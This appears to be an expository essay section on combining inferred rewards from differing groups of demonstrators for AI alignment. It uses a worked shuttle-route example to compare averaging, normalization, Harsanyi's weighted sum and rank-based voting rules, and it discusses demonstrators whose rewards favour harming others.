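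Pooling the data discards more information than averaging the rewards does. When passengers choose among all three routes with β = 1, 57% take A, 38% take B and only 5% take C. A single reward fitted to these choices assigns about 2.5 to A, about 2.1 to B and 0 to C. It ranks C last, although C is everybody's second choice and has the highest average reward. Methods that imitate each cluster also miss this compromise, since neither group demonstrates it.

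Comparing two routes at a time helps C a little. A beats C 57% of the time, and C beats B 62% of the time, so a fit to the pooled comparisons would rank C second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a fit favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower support, but here that is not enough to put C first.

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a correction that trains the reward only to predict which option wins each comparison, ignoring the margin. This recovers the order of the average rewards if people's rewards vary symmetrically around the average. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The shuttle passengers' rewards don't vary symmetrically, and the correction would also choose A, because A wins both of its comparisons. It would fail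 in the paper's opening example too, where 70% of users slightly prefer an option that the other 30% strongly oppose.

The loss in the shuttle example is small, 6 instead of 7, but Gölz and colleagues show that it can be much larger. They put everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, which makes β equal to 10 for the shuttle. At that value, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best possible average. The guarantee weakens as β rises, because decisive people make nearly the same choices whether they care a little or a lot.

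Averaging the rewards selects C, but if group 2's share fell below 30%, it would select A and group 2 would get nothing. Averaging also hides the disagreement between the groups. A population in which everyone agrees could have the same averages of 6, 4 and 7, so someone who kept only the averages could not tell that any route other than C would leave one group with nothing.

### Scales that behaviour does not reveal

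Multiplying all of group 2's rewards by k and dividing its β by k leaves its behaviour unchanged, but the averages become 6 for A, 4k for B and 4.2 + 2.8k for C. The best route is A if k is below about 0.64, C if k is between about 0.64 and 3.5, and B if k is above 3.5.

An analyst who fixes β at 1 for everybody unintentionally sets k and gives more influence to whichever group chooses more consistently. That group may be more consistent because its members care more, or only because they know the routes better.

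The usual remedy is to put everyone's rewards on a common scale before averaging. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this for people with a stake in how hospitals allocate donor hearts. It scales each person's list of weights to length 1 and takes the mean, and it notes that one could instead make each person's weights add up to 1. The choice can change which options the average favors. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two features and another cares equally about both. The average weights the first feature 2.4 times as heavily as the second if each list is scaled to length 1, and 3 times as heavily if each list adds up to 1. An option that is better by 1 on the first feature and worse by 2.7 on the second would therefore lower the average reward under the first rule and raise it under the second.

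Another common choice sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. In the shuttle example, C still has the highest average. But suppose there is also a fourth route, so rough that group 1 values it at −40, while group 2 values it at 0. Group 1's values for A, B and C then all fall in the top fifth of its scale, at 1, 0.8 and 0.94. The averages become 0.60 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.84 for C, so adding a route that nobody would choose makes the shuttle take B instead of C.

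*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied ways of combining preferences under risk all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. Choosing a normalization therefore means deciding how much one person's satisfaction counts against another's, and this cannot be inferred from demonstrations.

### How much an average concedes to a minority

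The best-known proposal to average moral preferences came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, about 14 each, to infer a list of weights for every participant. It proposed averaging these lists and having the car follow the result.

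Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this plan for a majority and a minority, with everyone in the same group agreeing. In their model, everyone's weights have length 1, so the scale problem does not arise, and the difference between the two options in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction. If the angle between the two groups' weights is φ, the groups disagree on a fraction φ/π of the dilemmas. If the angle between the average and the majority's weights is ψ, the minority wins a fraction ψ/φ of these disputes.

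That fraction is always below the minority's share, and it falls as the groups disagree more. For a minority of 40%, the formula gives 37% of disputes when the groups' weights are at right angles, 26% at 150 degrees and 11% at 170 degrees.

The result is worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true preferences exactly. If a 40% minority reports weights at right angles to the majority's, the majority can do this by tilting its report about 42 degrees the other way. Whenever both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority gets its way wherever they disagree. When the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, they never settle. Faking demonstrations is harder than faking survey answers because a driver would have to drive in a way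 she dislikes. Misreporting is therefore less of a concern for rewards inferred from everyday behaviour.

Feffer and colleagues also consider replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight makes lying pointless, but the majority always wins. Picking one person at random and following her preferences gives the minority its proportional share and also removes the reason to lie. In the shuttle example, however, this would select A 60% of the time and B 40%. Group 1 could expect 6 and group 2 could expect 4, so both would do worse than with C.

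### The case for a weighted sum

Everyone on the shuttle has to take the same route, so any choice favours some wishes over others, even if the rewards are not averaged. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, also gives a principled defence of using a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Suppose a fourth route is worth 5 to both groups. A coin toss between A and B is also worth 5 to each, so everyone is indifferent between the toss and the new route. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must value the new route at the average of its values for A and B. If the same conditions hold for every possible gamble, society's utility must be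 a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

The theorem does not supply the weights, and according to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), comparisons between people enter through the weights. Multiplying group 2's rewards by 4 and dividing its weight by 4 gives the same sum. The theorem therefore supports some weighted sum of the groups' rewards, but it gives no reason to prefer the one that uses population shares as weights and whatever scale the inference produced.

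The conditions are also open to dispute. If the two groups were equal in size, A and B would have the same total, so the conditions would require society to be indifferent between choosing A and tossing a coin between A and B. Many people would think the toss fairer because it gives both groups a chance.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Otherwise people can agree only because they expect different outcomes. For example, two groups might both support a road toll because one believes the money will pay for buses and the other believes it will pay for car parks. The paper argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may do better with other rules in practice.

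People's rewards could also be multiplied together instead of added. Multiplying group 2's rewards by k then multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice no longer depends on the scale of the rewards, but it does depend on where their zero is set. With the rewards in the table, the product favours C, because A and B each give someone a reward of 0. If 20 is added to all of group 2's rewards, which doesn't change that group's choices, the product favours A. The maximin rule requires both a common scale and a common zero.

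### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Voting rules avoid both problems by using only the order in which people rank the options. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) extends these rules to an infinite set of policies. It represents each policy by its frequencies f_π, so the possible policies fill a region of space. A person's score for a policy is the fraction of the region's volume made up of policies she likes less. Rescaling her reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change her score.

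On the shuttle, a policy is a set of probabilities for the three routes, and the possible policies fill a triangle. Both groups prefer C to exactly 70% of the triangle. Group 1 prefers A to all of it and group 2 to none of it. Different voting rules use these scores differently:

- The Borda rule adds up everyone's scores. A gets 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.7, and no mixture of routes does better than C.
- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest score as high as possible. It also picks C.
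- Plurality counts the people who get their favourite policy. It picks A.
- Approval voting counts the people whose score reaches a threshold. At 70%, everyone approves of C. At 80%, no policy satisfies both groups, so the rule sides with group 1.
- The proportional veto core lets 40% of the people rule out the 40% of policies they like least. Group 2 can therefore block A, and group 1 can block B, but neither can block C.

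None of these results depends on k, though they differ from one another. Using ranks therefore removes the problem of scale, but the analyst must still choose a rule.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are and whatever they want. The centre of the region is such a policy, because any straight cut through the centre of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of its volume on each side. This guarantee is weak, since each person might still prefer about 63% of the alternatives. The max-quantile rule is meant to do better, and a computer can find its policy efficiently if it can estimate volumes. For plurality, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a result close to the best unless P = NP.

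The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses reward when something goes wrong there. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random number, then measured how well each agent did on a scale from its worst policy to its best. The Gini index is 0 when all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is based on the product of all agents' results, and higher is better.

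| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Worst-off agent first | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

With five agents who each cared about a different warehouse, the sum of rewards gave almost no weight to one of them. But the two rules that use raw rewards were bound to do badly, because the random multipliers affected them and were removed from the measures of success. The experiment shows that raw sums are unsafe when scales are arbitrary. It doesn't test whether ranks beat a sum of normalized rewards, which would be a simpler fix.

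Ranks have two drawbacks. They discard differences in how much people care, so someone who needs the scenic route because motorways give her panic attacks counts the same as someone who likes the view. They also depend on how the analyst describes the options. Suppose the shuttle's software lists B twice, as two actions with the same effect. There are then more policies that group 2 prefers to C, so the max-quantile rule takes B about a quarter of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe how near-copies of an answer can similarly distort reward models.

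Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. *Welfarist Control Design* restates the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule using only rankings of three or more options can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator.

### Serving each person by their own reward

If passengers could travel separately, each could take her favourite route and get 10, compared with 7 from C, the best compromise. This is the strongest reason for keeping the clusters apart, but it depends on assigning people correctly. Someone placed in the wrong group gets 0, so separate routes beat C on average only if more than 70% of assignments are right. Several of the methods described earlier do not reach that accuracy on real or realistic data. A system can use C for people it is unsure about.

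Keeping the clusters' rewards is useful even when everyone must share a decision. The analyst can recompute the compromise when the groups' sizes change, try several rules and see who loses under each. Halpern and colleagues describe how a language model can also use a set of rewards to show several answers side by side, draft a statement the groups could accept, or vary its answers in proportion to the population's views. They also describe a way to fit a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the population's, without first sorting people into clusters.

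Halpern and colleagues warn that going further and fitting a reward to each individual can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. This approach also works only when a choice mostly affects the person making it.

### The driver who aims at other cars

The Demolition and Nasty drivers in the 2011 highway experiment tried to hit other cars, as did one of Choi and Kim's three drivers. All the formulas above treat this goal the same way as a preference for the left lane.

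Suppose the four styles are equally common, and the weight on collisions is −1 for Safe and Student and +1 for Demolition and Nasty, so the average is 0. The weight on the off-road strip is −1 for Safe and Demolition and 0 for the other two, so the average is −0.5. A car that followed these average weights would hit another vehicle rather than touch the strip. Giving each driver a car that follows their own reward would be no better, since the Demolition driver's car would ram other vehicles.

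Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' motivating example was surveillance, where a program infers the intentions of people in a place such as a train station and classifies them as "normal" or "threatening". They did not propose to serve everyone. A surveillance program would need to detect a cluster of dangerous drivers, and averaging its reward with the others would defeat that purpose. The same clusters can therefore be used to satisfy people's aims or to decide whom to watch, and the inferred rewards don't determine which.

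However, excluding a cluster because of its reward is risky, since demonstrators who seem to prefer danger may have judged poorly or, as in the 2011 simulator, been playing a role. An analyst who drops a cluster should be able to say what its members did and whom that would harm.

Judging the options may be better than judging the people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a society could decide which options to allow, leaving the final choice for later. Each person ranks the options and marks those she finds acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it imposes too much on a minority, or because a clearly better one exists.

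Their rule for protecting minorities adapts the veto core. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the other options to it. On the shuttle, group 2 has a share of 40%, so the fraction must exceed 0.6. Its members rank two of the three routes above A, so they can block A if they all find it unacceptable. With a share of 30% they could not, because the fraction would have to exceed 0.7. A variant makes an option harder to block when more people accept it. In five datasets on elections, the ethics of AI and moral dilemmas, rules that don't guarantee one of these protections in theory also violated it in practice.

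Counting acceptance would not always protect the victims. Half of the drives in the 2011 experiment aimed at other cars, so a threshold of 50% might permit ramming, and the people in the other cars had no say. A rule against ramming has to come from outside the demonstrations, for instance from traffic law. With that rule in place, the Demolition driver's reward can still count. The rest of it favors staying on the road, which the Safe driver also wants.
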